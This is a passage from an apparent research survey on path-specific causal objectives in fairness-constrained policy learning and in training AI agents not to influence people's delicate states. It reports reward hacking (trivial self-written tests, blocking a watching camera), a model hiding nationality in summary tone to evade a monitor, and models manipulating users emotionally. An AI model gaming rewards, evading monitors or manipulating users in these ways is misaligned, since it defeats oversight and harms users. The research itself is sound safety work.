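The first theorem covers only exact constraints. A slight change in the population can make a policy violate an exact constraint, but a policy well within a tolerance can still satisfy it after the change. In the example with two kinds of school, the policy with equal overall rates admits half of group 0 at both kinds, but a third of group 1 at rural schools and two thirds at city schools. A tolerance of 17 percentage points at each kind of school would therefore permit it. With a tolerance below about 16.7 points, every permitted policy is still dominated, because no pair of cut-offs keeps both gaps that small. Whether a tolerance permits an undominated policy therefore depends on how much the difference between the groups varies with W.

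The theorem also doesn't cover constraints on a single population average, which Nabi and colleagues use, because it requires at least two values of W. Nilforoshan and colleagues, whose theorem it is, remark that policies under such constraints are typically still dominated. But with only one average to control, two cut-offs may be enough to satisfy the constraint. For example, the policy with equal overall rates has cut-offs of 70 and 60 percent and is the best possible policy for a stakeholder with β = 0.1.

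However, constraining only a single average does not guarantee an undominated policy. The threshold rule derived earlier applies a penalty λD to each case, where D depends on the person's mediators and background. If D varies among people of the same race, the rule can admit someone with a lower chance of graduating ahead of someone with a higher one. All the stakeholders in the college example would prefer to swap the two.

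The assumption that stakeholders agree on the order of applicants within a race is more fragile. Someone may want to help rural applicants from group 1 specifically, because they lag behind. Equal rates at each kind of school give these applicants 50 more places than equal overall rates do, but produce five fewer graduates. A stakeholder who would give up one graduate for fewer than ten such places prefers this supposedly dominated policy.

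The college model's utility is another reason to disagree, because it counts every admitted student who graduates, including some who would have graduated elsewhere if rejected. In the simulation's equations, a well-prepared applicant with M = 2 has an 88 percent chance of graduating if admitted and 82 percent if rejected. For an applicant with M = 0, the chances are 50 and 38 percent. A college that wants more graduates of its own prefers the first applicant, but a government that wants more graduates overall should prefer the second, because admission raises that applicant's chance of graduating by 12 points rather than 6. Their utilities order applicants of the same race differently, so the theorem does not apply to the two together.

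### Utilities that leave something out

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2026), in *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, agree that constraints on policies can have bad consequences, but they attribute the problem to the utility. Constraining a policy already compromises the original utility, so they propose changing the utility openly.

Their test uses the value of information, which is the increase in expected utility from knowing one more variable before deciding. The designer first names the essential features, which would be legitimate grounds for a decision even if they were correlated with the protected attribute. A utility passes the test if someone who knew the essential features would gain nothing from also knowing the protected attribute.

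Suppose an employer values a new worker by quality of work times hours worked, and the protected attribute is whether the worker will take parental leave. Leave reduces hours, so the employer gains by guessing from an application who will take it. But future leave has no causal effect on the application, so there is no path from leave to the decision, and a path constraint permits the guessing. Jørgensen and colleagues instead replace hours with the difference between a worker's hours and the average for people with the same leave status. If quality is the essential feature, this removes the employer's reason to guess.

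They also respond to the lottery result. In their example, a grade equals ability plus a bias for or against the applicant's group, plus random noise. The noise would have been different if the applicant had belonged to the other group. A constraint on all paths from group to decision permits only a lottery. To maximize the ability of admitted students, the college would instead subtract the bias from each grade and admit applicants whose adjusted grade is above a cut-off. This policy treats two applicants from different groups with the same grade differently because the same grade indicates different abilities. It also requires the college to know how large the bias is.

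A simulation with 100,000 applicants and 50,000 places adds 0.07 to the utility of admitting someone from a minority group. This amount is chosen so that group membership has no value of information once the score on a mathematics test is known.

| | Original utility | Modified utility |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 25,670 | 25,573 |
| Minority students admitted | 11,057 | 13,114 |
| Minority graduates | 5,067 | 5,461 |

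The college loses 97 graduates, or 0.4 percent, and admits 2,057 more minority students. This is the kind of trade-off Nilforoshan and colleagues recommend, with a principle for choosing β. But only about one in five of the additional minority students graduate, and neither utility includes the value of a place to those who do not.

Changing the utility still requires a moral choice, much like choosing which paths to forbid, because someone has to say which features are essential. It can also permit decisions that many people would reject. In another of their examples, an employer needs physically strong workers but knows only applicants' hair length. Because strength is an essential feature, the test permits the employer to use hair length as a clue to sex and therefore to strength. Jørgensen and colleagues concede that this seems unfair, but doubt that hiring at random would be better.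 Someone who objects to the path itself has a reason to choose random hiring.

The Pareto argument therefore depends on what the utility contains. If it includes everything that matters, a binding constraint rules out a better policy. If it leaves something out, a policy with lower utility need not be worse. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of a hospital that judges staff partly by colleagues' ratings, which are biased against one group. Everyone who accepts those ratings may wrongly agree that a constrained hiring policy is worse.

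In the example with three messages, forbidding any gain through persuasion lowers the score by 2.2 points per user. This is a pure loss if the score fully reflects each user's interest in making up their own mind. If it doesn't, the constraint may be protecting something worth more than 2.2 points. Correcting the utility would be better in principle, but some interests are hard to quantify, including those in what later work calls delicate states. In those cases, a constraint is useful only if the omitted harm comes through the forbidden path, as the parental leave example shows.

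### Fairness of actions and outcomes in recent policy learning

Recent work on policy learning pays more attention to the outcomes of decisions. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes action fairness, which compares how a policy treats different groups, from outcome fairness, which compares how the groups fare afterwards. A training programme may admit men and women equally yet help one group less because its members have caring duties or no transport.

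Bian and colleagues work out when a policy can achieve both kinds of fairness. Suppose that, among people with the same characteristics, group 1 does 2 points better than group 0 if both receive an action and 1 point worse if neither does. If the policy takes the action with the same probability p for both groups, their outcomes are equal when 2p − (1 − p) = 0, so p = 1/3. If group 1 were ahead in both cases, no p would work. So when a policy can achieve both kinds of fairness exactly, its probabilities are generally fixed, and the designer has no freedom to maximize value. This is almost as restrictive as the lottery in the college example.

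Their method first looks for policies whose unfairness in actions cannot fall without increasing unfairness in outcomes, or the reverse. It then picks the one with the highest value. They applied it to records of 18,276 Belgian drivers, whom an insurer classifies as high-risk or not, and to 335 applicants for entrepreneurship training. Gender is the protected attribute in both. The table measures unfairness as the average squared gap between men and women whose other characteristics are the same.

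| Policy | Insurance: value | Action unfairness | Outcome unfairness | Training: value | Action unfairness | Outcome unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value | −9.38 | 0.33 | 1.14 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Fair actions only | −10.22 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Fair outcomes only | −10.34 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Both | −10.16 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

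Bian and colleagues conclude that their method improves fairness without compromising overall revenue, but the insurer's value falls from −9.38 to −10.16. They define customers' welfare as the negative of the insurer's reward, so in every case customers gain exactly what the insurer loses. A constraint therefore cannot make both worse off, and the objection does not apply.

In the training data, the policy meant to balance both kinds of fairness is less fair on both than the policy that considers only actions. The method allows some slack in its fairness targets for sampling error. If Bian and colleagues used the same formula as for the insurance data, the slack was about 0.26, which is larger than the policy's measured unfairness of either kind. The policy's high value of 0.22 may therefore be due more to loose targets than to a good compromise.

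Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, study how to assign unemployed people in Switzerland to labour-market programmes. They transform the data to remove the dependence between protected attributes and the features used for decisions, learn a simple decision tree, and translate it back into the original features. They chose a statistical definition of fairness to avoid having to model how protected attributes affect everything else. The fairness requirement reduced average employment chances only slightly, but some types of unemployed people gained and others lost. Most of these changes occurred among people with weak ties to the labour market, so people who are already struggling can lose more than the small average reduction suggests.

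Another approach puts efficiency first. Kim, Nethery and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference*, ask which American coal-fired power plants should install scrubbers to remove sulphur dioxide from their emissions. Wind carries pollution to many places, so a scrubber at one plant affects both richer and poorer communities. Kim and colleagues consider only policies under which neither group could be made better off without making the other worse off, and choose the least unfair of these within a budget. They point out that a policy can satisfy the usual counterfactual definitions of fairness without meeting this condition.

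In the example with 2,400 applicants, the college's choice also depends on the order of its priorities. A college that puts efficiency first and then minimizes the larger of the two gaps chooses equal overall rates, while one that puts fairness first chooses equal rates at each kind of school.

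## 2022 onward: agents trained to disregard effects through a person's state

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over a series of actions. An agent that recommends articles and earns a reward for each click can collect more reward by learning what people like, or by changing what they like so that they become easier to predict. To prevent the second strategy by adjusting the reward, a designer would have to specify which preferences people ought to have. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) instead proposes training the agent so that it gains nothing from changing preferences.

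### Delicate and stable states

They divide the agent's environment into a robust state S, for which a designer can write a sensible reward, and a delicate state Z. (S no longer stands for a protected attribute.) A state is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example.

A reward can be hard to write for several reasons. There may be no ethical way to rank the possible values of Z, or nobody may trust the designers to rank them. The law may forbid the agent to influence Z, as with the market price of an asset. If Z is the program that computes the agent's own reward, a penalty for tampering is useless, because an agent that rewrites the program can delete the penalty too.

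Removing the agent's reason to influence Z makes the agent safe only if Z is also stable, meaning that side effects of actions aimed at something else are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut when someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others try to influence them from many directions.

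### Control incentives

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph in which some nodes are an agent's decisions and others are its rewards. The agent has a control incentive over a variable if it could raise its expected return by influencing that variable. If the diagram has only one decision, it allows a control incentive over a variable X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a reward.

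In the recommender, the path is recommendation → preferences → clicks. The reward is calculated only from clicks, but recommendations can still affect it by changing preferences. Leaving Z out of the reward function is therefore not enough if Z affects a variable that is included.

The path-specific objective cuts this path. It scores an action a by

E[U(a, Z(a'))],

where U is the return and a' is the baseline action. The robust state responds to the agent's real action, while the delicate state evolves as it would have under the baseline. For later steps, the calculation fills in the actions that the agent currently expects to take. This is the same nested counterfactual that Nabi and colleagues maximized for HIV patients, with the delicate state in place of adherence.

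An invented example shows why the incentive disappears. A service recommends either a sports article or a puzzle on each of two days. At first, a user clicks on sports with probability 0.6 and on puzzles with probability 0.5. But a puzzle on day one gets the user hooked, which raises the probability of clicking on a puzzle on day two to 0.9. An ordinary agent shows two puzzles, for an expected 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 clicks, compared with 1.2 for two sports articles.

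Suppose the baseline is a sports article on day one. Whatever the agent shows that day, the objective scores day two as if the user still had their original tastes, so the best day-two score is 0.6. A puzzle on day one then scores 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 in total, and a sports article scores 1.2. If the designer had chosen the puzzle as the baseline, day two would be worth 0.9 whichever item the agent showed, and the sports article would still lead by 0.1. The agent can't change the day-two score, so it has no incentive to get the user hooked.

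### Three ways to set the baseline

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt describe three ways to decide how the delicate state, Z, would have evolved. They consider a policy baseline the most principled, in which the designer simulates a trusted policy and records what happens to Z. If that is impossible, the designer can assume a rule for how Z changes between steps. The simplest option is to freeze Z at its current value, which works if Z would have changed little. The baseline must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, because that would reopen the path through Z.

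The choice matters when the reward for a permitted action depends on Z. Suppose the service can hire a puzzle editor, which is worthwhile only if people will want puzzles next year. If tastes are shifting towards puzzles regardless of what the service does, an agent trained with tastes held fixed will undervalue hiring the editor.

Taylor (2016) gave an earlier, one-step version of the idea in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, which formalized Chris Olah's suggestion that an AI could maximize its reward signal while ignoring any effect on the source code that computes the signal. Such an AI would have no incentive to rewrite the code. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt extend the idea to many steps, during which robust and delicate states can affect each other. They also show that several other proposals amount to choosing a baseline. One proposal, for example,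 is to learn a model of a person's preferences, freeze it, and reward the agent according to the frozen model.

### Why the designer needs a simulator

Experiments can identify the path-specific effect of an action over one step, but not over several. The obstacle is a recanting witness, here a variable that carries the action's influence to the return along both a path that the objective keeps and one that it cuts. (A stray negative in the paper's own sentence reverses this condition.)

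In the recommender, the set of users who return tomorrow is such a variable. Today's recommendation affects who returns, and the number of returning users affects tomorrow's clicks along a permitted path. But who returns also determines whose tastes tomorrow's articles will shape, and those tastes affect later clicks along the forbidden path. The set of returning users would have to respond to the real action along the permitted path and to the baseline along the forbidden one.

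A simulator avoids this problem because the designer can run it twice with the same random numbers. The first run follows the baseline and records how Z evolves. The second follows the candidate action but uses the recorded values of Z. Together, the runs give both halves of the nested counterfactual for the same simulated people, though the result is only as accurate as the simulator's model of how people change.

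If the estimated baseline is wrong, the agent plans for tastes that people would not have had, and may serve them badly. But it still gets no reward for changing their tastes, because the estimate doesn't depend on its action. Removing the incentive therefore requires much less knowledge than enforcing a limit on the forbidden effect, which the designer would have to measure.

### Barging for ice cream

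In the paper's first experiment, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point because the ice cream has mostly melted by the time the agent arrives. The short path earns 10 points, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can clear the way by pushing them into a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

To judge the results, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also compute a corrected return that subtracts 11 points for barging. The agents never see it.

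| Agent | Behaviour | Return | Corrected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10 percent chance of a random action at each step | Takes the long way unless the path is already clear | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agent uses the frozen baseline, so it scores every action as if the person were still on the path. The short way remains blocked in this calculation, so barging gains nothing and the long way is the best option.

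The last row shows how the agent reacts when the delicate state changes by accident. The gap of 0.53 between the two returns implies that it barges in about 5 percent of runs. Once the person is in the river, the objective is calculated from that state, and the agent takes the short way. An agent that always took the long way would have a corrected return of only about 0.5. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt regard this flexibility as desirable in many cases. But if the agent could also pull the person out of the river, the objective would give it no reason to, because helping the person is also an effect on the delicate state.

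In a setting this simple, a designer could penalize barging and get the same behaviour. The example shows how the objective works, but the method is meant for cases where nobody can write such a penalty.

### A recommender that shifts its users' tastes

The second experiment is closer to such a case. It uses a simulation by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike with ten types of user and ten types of article. Small neural networks choose which articles to show and earn 1 point per click. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and all users become more interested in the topics they see. The networks learn from clicks at every step. Every ten steps, copies of the best networks also replace the worst, which favours networks whose users have become predictable.

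Farquhar, Carey and Everitt treat preferences as delicate but loyalty as robust, since there is nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service. They change only the score used to choose which networks to copy, computing it as if preferences had followed one of three baselines. The policy baseline uses the preferences that result from simulated random recommendations. The assumed-drift baseline has each user like their favourite topic slightly more at every step. The frozen baseline uses the preferences from the start of the simulation.

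Over 100 runs of 2,000 steps, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though the policy baseline did slightly better. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15 percent longer. An earlier method, which keeps moving the networks between groups of users, looked effective at first, but only because it slowed learning. It eventually made the networks more accurate, and preferences drifted further.

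None of the path-specific versions stopped the drift. Even random recommendations caused some, because users in this simulation grow fonder of whatever they see. Accurate recommendations cause more because they repeatedly show each user the same topics. A network that recommends accurately therefore changes users' tastes even without any incentive to do so.

### When side effects do the harm

The recommender is thus an unstable environment, and removing the incentive solves only part of the problem. Likewise, a path-specific objective still favoured the most persuasive of the three messages.

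Farquhar, Carey and Everitt give a more worrying version, in which the articles that most interest someone with a given world view would also radicalize them. They link this to a criticism by Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*. If a delicate state is statistically related to the reward, an agent may systematically influence that state even without a control incentive over it, and to the user this could look just like manipulation.

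A designer can show that a state is unstable by finding one ordinary behaviour that harms it, but no similar test can show that a state is stable. By definition, some behaviour would damage a manipulable state, so stability depends on how likely the agent is to happen upon that behaviour. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest that it is reasonable to assume stability for systems that designers can isolate, such as the code that computes a reward, and for those that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences. The second suggestion seems less secure. Political beliefs have withstood the influence of newspapers and neighbours, but that is weak evidence that they would withstand a system that picks the next article for each person individually and usually predicts what will hold their attention.

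The method also requires the designer to draw the causal graph, decide which part of the state counts as delicate, and observe that part at least partially. The simulation supplies all of this, but for real beliefs and preferences, each requirement is a separate research problem or moral decision.

### Cutting the path that carries lies

Preventing deception is an obvious use for path-specific objectives, because a deceiver gains by changing what someone else believes. *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, by Francis Rhys Ward and others, proposed a causal definition of deception. Roughly, one agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the deceiver doesn't believe it. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested two ways to prevent deception in small games.

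In their war game, a player is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The player knows its type and chooses to defend or retreat. An opponent sees that choice and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the player is weak. The player earns 2 points if the opponent doesn't attack, and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. A player that always defends fools the opponent when weak, and earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 points on average. An honest player, which retreats when weak, earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8.

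The path-specific version removes the arrow from the player's choice to the opponent's choice during training. The player then controls only whether it gets the point for a choice that suits its own type, so it learns to play honestly.

The other game shows the drawback of this approach. The player knows which of three numbers is correct and signals one to a partner, who bets. The player earns points when the partner bets correctly, but one time in ten it would earn more from a particular wrong bet. All of the player's reward depends on the partner's bet, so with that arrow removed, every policy scores the same and the player learns nothing, not even to report the correct number.

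Sahbane and colleagues compare this with shielding, which starts from a policy known to be honest and replaces it only with better policies that pass a check for deception. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games. But the check goes through every possible situation, which is feasible only because the games are tiny. Shielding also needs an honest policy to start from, and in many real problems nobody has one.

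The failure in the betting game comes from the choice of path. The arrow from one person's signal to another's decision carries true information as well as lies, so cutting it also removes the incentive to teach, persuade or coordinate. For example, a language tutor trained this way would gain nothing from its pupils learning the language. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) places Farquhar, Carey and Everitt among researchers who aim to remove all incentives to influence people, and addresses the harder question of what to aim for when some changes in people's preferences may be legitimate. Philosophers still disagree about which changes are legitimate, and a causal graph can distinguish legitimate from illegitimate influence only if the two run along different arrows.

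### Rewarding approval in place of consequences

Later work removes paths from the objective in a cruder way that is easier to apply to language models. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designers would not want. It focuses on multi-step hacks, where an early action sets up a later reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages these because it credits early actions with the rewards that follow.

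MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It trains the agent to choose, at each step, the action that maximizes

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues use the rule for control incentives to show what changes. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has one only over the current state, the immediate reward and the approval.

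This method resembles a path-specific objective in that training no longer rewards effects along certain paths. But it replaces all paths through the future, harmful or not, with the overseer's forecast. It needs no baseline action, nested counterfactual or list of delicate states. The agent can still gain by making the overseer think well of a bad action. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt would probably want to cut this path, because the overseer's opinion is part of a person's state. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues acknowledge this incentive and expect other methods to deal with hacks that take a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear.

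### Two tests on language models

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two tasks with two steps each. In both tasks, they used the same rewards for MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning.

In the programming task, the model first writes ten tests for a problem and then writes code to pass them. Another model checks whether the tests are correct but not whether they cover the problem. Over ten training runs, ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to repeat one trivial test. When asked to sort a list, for example, it tested only a list that was already sorted and wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. It earned high measured reward but did badly on good tests it had not seen. The MONA model earned less measured reward and wrote better code. The model was otherwise too good at these problems to improve, so it was prompted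 to act as a bad programmer. The size of the difference may therefore not carry over to normal use.

The loan task is closer to the fairness problems described earlier. The model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it after reading only the rewritten version. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality. In the invented data, the applicant's cash flow predicts the right answer 70 percent of the time, and nationality always does. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the best average score possible without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

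The ordinary model scored above 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively if the applicant was English than if they were Welsh. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference. In causal terms, the forbidden path runs from nationality through the summary to the decision. MONA blocked this path without holding any variable at a baseline, because the model was no longer rewarded in the first step for improving its results in the second.

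### How the overseer forms its approval

The protection depends on where the approval comes from. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let that copy make the loan decision, and used the resulting reward as the approval. The model again learned to encode nationality in the tone, now in a way that swayed the frozen copy, because basing approval on outcomes had restored the path from the summary through the decision to the reward.

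Approval must therefore depend on whether a plan looks good in advance, which limits what the agent can learn. AlphaGo, a program that beat a Go champion in 2016, played a move that experts first took for a mistake. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues accept this limit for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate, but do not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

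Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied the effects of an imperfect overseer. The agent should push one box into a hole in a small grid while a camera watches, but it can score twice by blocking the camera with a box. In the original results, an ordinary agent did this in 91.5 percent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 percent. With perfect approval, MONA agents showed no hacking and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent of cases.

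Heath replaced the perfect approval with a model that had learned from examples to tell intended behaviour from hacking. In the best run, the agent never hacked but behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, as Heath recognizes, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has few opportunities to hack. Heath also trained the agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Longer training might have improved its behaviour or brought the hacking back.

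### Goals that come from outside the objective

All these methods change what training rewards, but a language model can also get a goal from whoever writes its instructions. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulation in long conversations, studied this in 4,000 additional dialogues with DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4. The model had instructions either to respect the user's autonomy or to pursue another goal, such as steering the user towards an option, keeping the conversation going or making the user more dependent. DeepSeek-V3.2 responded to these other goals by turning to emotional strategies that weaken the user's autonomy and resistance.

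As in the betting game, such goals can be reached only through the other person, so an agent that disregarded effects on the user's state would have nothing to work towards. But *CogManip* does not test a model trained with a path-specific objective, and it is unclear whether a model trained that way on one set of tasks would still ignore the user's state when instructed to do the opposite.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason for doubt. Its example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. The developers can check its answers about temperature, rain and wind, but have no record of sunshine. An honest AI reports its best guess about the sunshine, while another AI gives whatever answer the developers would judge to be true. The two can behave identically on every question the developers can check. Friedl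 and colleagues prove that no training based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct.

Their theorem concerns honesty and does not mention path-specific objectives. Still, a path-specific objective also selects an agent by how its behaviour scores in training. It can ensure that misleading people does not raise that score, but an agent that had learned to seek people's agreement could score the same as one that had not.

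## How well a path constraint describes an agent barred from influencing people

A path-specific objective doesn't limit how much an agent influences people. A designer who wants a limit has to add one, either on the outcomes the influence causes or on the change in people themselves. The table compares the objective with these two caps, each set at zero, for the service with three messages. The last column uses the earlier story about hidden enthusiasm, in which a trial gives the same results but being persuaded affects nobody's score.

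| Rule | Quantity for action a | Choice if persuasion adds 4 points | Choice if persuasion affects nobody's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objective | E[Y(a, M(0))], as high as possible | Message 1 | Message 1 |
| Outcome cap | E[Y(0, M(a))] − E[Y(0)], at most zero | Message 2 | Message 1 |
| State cap | E[M(a)] − E[M(0)], exactly zero | Message 2 | Message 2 |

When persuasion adds 4 points, the objective favours message 1, which produces the full forbidden effect of 2.0. Either the outcome cap or the state cap prevents this. In the other case, message 1 still changes the minds of half the users, but they would have scored just as well without being persuaded. The outcome cap therefore permits message 1, and only the state cap rules it out.

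The state cap comes closest to barring an agent from influencing people, and it also needs the least causal theory. It limits the total effect of the action on M, which a randomized trial can measure without nested counterfactuals or cross-world independence. The cap is therefore not strictly a constraint on a path-specific effect. Because it limits an average, it can also miss changes in opposite directions that cancel out. Message 2 persuades as many users as the baseline does, but if it persuades entirely different ones, 40 percent of users end up in a different state of mind than they would under the baseline.

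The two caps can also diverge in practice. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models talk to 14,779 British adults about real petitions. Persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with conversations on a neutral topic. Effects on support for a petition did not predict effects on signing, with a correlation of 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second.

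With so few conditions, Hackenburg and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate correlation. But in the second experiment, the strategy with the weakest effect on attitudes raised support by only 0.02 standard deviations, while every strategy raised signing by at least 16.2 points. A cap on attitude change would hardly have restricted a model that used this weakest strategy, even though the strategy got many more people to sign.

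These are total effects, so they don't show how much of the extra signing came from changes in attitude. Much of it probably didn't, because the effects on signing were concentrated among people who already supported the petition. A designer could fix the cap by adding intentions, emotions and habits to M. But each addition needs its own measure and tolerance, and an agent that isn't allowed to change anything about a person can do little to help them.

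### Choosing a baseline for the agent's own actions

In the fairness methods, the cause is an attribute such as race, which takes only a few values, and the records usually include many people with each value. Here the cause is the agent's own action, which could be any of countless messages. Most of these have never been sent, so past data contain little evidence about their effects. The designer also has to decide what counts as having no influence.

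*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this decision can matter. It reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in which Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, tried to sway participants' views on public policy, investments or health supplements. A control group read cards that also favoured one side, so the experiments measure the model's total effect on beliefs and behaviour relative to reading those cards.

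On investments, the model was more persuasive than the cards. On health, a version with a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did, possibly because the health cards looked like reviews from a focus group, which participants may have found especially convincing. With the cards as the baseline, this version of the model would pass any upper limit on how often it strengthens preferences, but it might not if the baseline were silence.

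Requiring the agent to stay within the limit for each of several baselines would stop a designer from picking a convenient one. However, there may be no action that satisfies every limit. If 20 percent of users would support a policy after silence and 30 percent after a neutral summary, no message can keep support within 4 points of both figures.

### Steering people back

A state cap can reward an agent for undoing changes as well as for avoiding them. Suppose an assistant accurately explains a tax reform, and support among its users rises from 20 to 50 percent. If the cap applies to the final change, the assistant can comply by arguing against the reform until support falls back to 20 percent. The measured change is zero, although the assistant has swayed its users twice.

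Researchers who study the side effects of AI agents call this offsetting. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) lists it among the bad incentives that a poor baseline can create. Another such incentive is interference, in which an agent prevents changes that would have happened without it. For example, an assistant that had to keep users' opinions as they were on the first day would have a reason to stop them from changing their minds.

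One remedy is to compare each step with what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) explains that this stepwise baseline removes the agent's incentive to offset its earlier effects. In the tax example, support would stay at 50 percent if the assistant said nothing more, so arguing support back down counts as a change of 30 points.

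But some offsetting is desirable. An assistant that has misled people should correct itself, even though a stepwise baseline treats the correction as new influence. The designer could exempt corrections, but someone would then have to judge which earlier statements were false. Inaction is also a poor standard for safe behaviour when it can cause harm, as it can for a user who relies on an assistant for reminders to take medicine.

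Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested a penalty in a simulation where some tastes make users more predictable and so more profitable. They compare users' actual preferences with two "safe" alternatives: the users' initial preferences, and those they would develop if they saw random recommendations. The penalty is the difference between

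engagement judged by actual preferences − engagement judged by safe preferences.

Both terms use the items that people chose under the new recommender, and the difference between them is roughly the engagement that the recommender gains by changing preferences. Despite the paper's title, the penalty is a soft version of the outcome cap, because it does not penalize a change in preferences that adds no engagement.

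Carroll and colleagues give equal weight to engagement judged by the actual, initial and random-recommendation preferences. The sum of the three equals three times the actual engagement minus both penalties, so each unit of forbidden gain is penalized one third as much as a unit of actual engagement is rewarded. The gains in the table are calculated from their published scores.

| Recommender | Engagement | Gain relative to initial preferences | Gain relative to preferences under random recommendations |
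|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | 7.57 | 8.58 |
| Considers only the next step, no penalty | 5.71 | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | −0.93 | 0.71 |
| Considers only the next step, with penalty | 6.20 | 2.59 | 3.10 |

For the recommender that plans ahead, the penalty removed nearly all of the gain from changed preferences and reduced engagement by 30 percent. Unlike most evidence on influence, these figures approximate a path-specific effect, but they come from simulated users.

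The penalty still gives the recommender an incentive to influence users. Preferences affect both which items people choose and how much they like them, but the calculation replaces real preferences with initial ones only when scoring how much people like the items. The recommender can therefore raise the score based on initial preferences by keeping the real user's tastes where they started. Carroll and colleagues warn that a system optimizing this measure alone would act to keep preferences static.

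In a full nested counterfactual, the simulated user would also choose items using the baseline preferences. The recommender could then not affect that term by changing the real user's tastes, so a path-specific objective creates no incentive to offset changes in those tastes. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt distinguish an agent that does not intend to affect a state from one that tries to keep the state constant. The approach has the same drawback seen with message 1.

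### Separating information from manipulation

Ordinary help often works by changing what people believe. If an assistant tells a traveller that their train is cancelled, the traveller's beliefs change and the trip goes better. Both caps forbid this at a tolerance of zero, so the designer has to treat information and manipulation as separate routes to a change of mind. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that a person can weigh, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens the person's ability to weigh them.

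Separating the routes can substantially increase the value the service achieves. Suppose that, of the 2.0 points message 1 gains through persuasion, 1.4 come from facts and 0.6 from pressure. With a limit of 0.5 on pressure alone, the service can show the message to 83 percent of its users and reach a value of 4.43, compared with 3.15 when the same limit covers all persuasion.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) provides the closest evidence for such a split. In the first of its two experiments, an AI model tried to talk 1,290 Americans out of a conspiracy theory they believed. The experiment varied one element of the conversation at a time across groups.

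| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| The model informs instead of persuading | 11.6 |
| Participants know in advance that the model will try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| The model's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| The model persuades without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Each figure is a change from before to after the conversation. It should be close to a total effect, since belief fell by only 1.4 points in the second experiment's control group. The 7.1-point difference between the first and last rows comes closest to measuring an effect along the information route. The experiment separates the components of the treatment, much as a nicotine patch separates nicotine from smoke.

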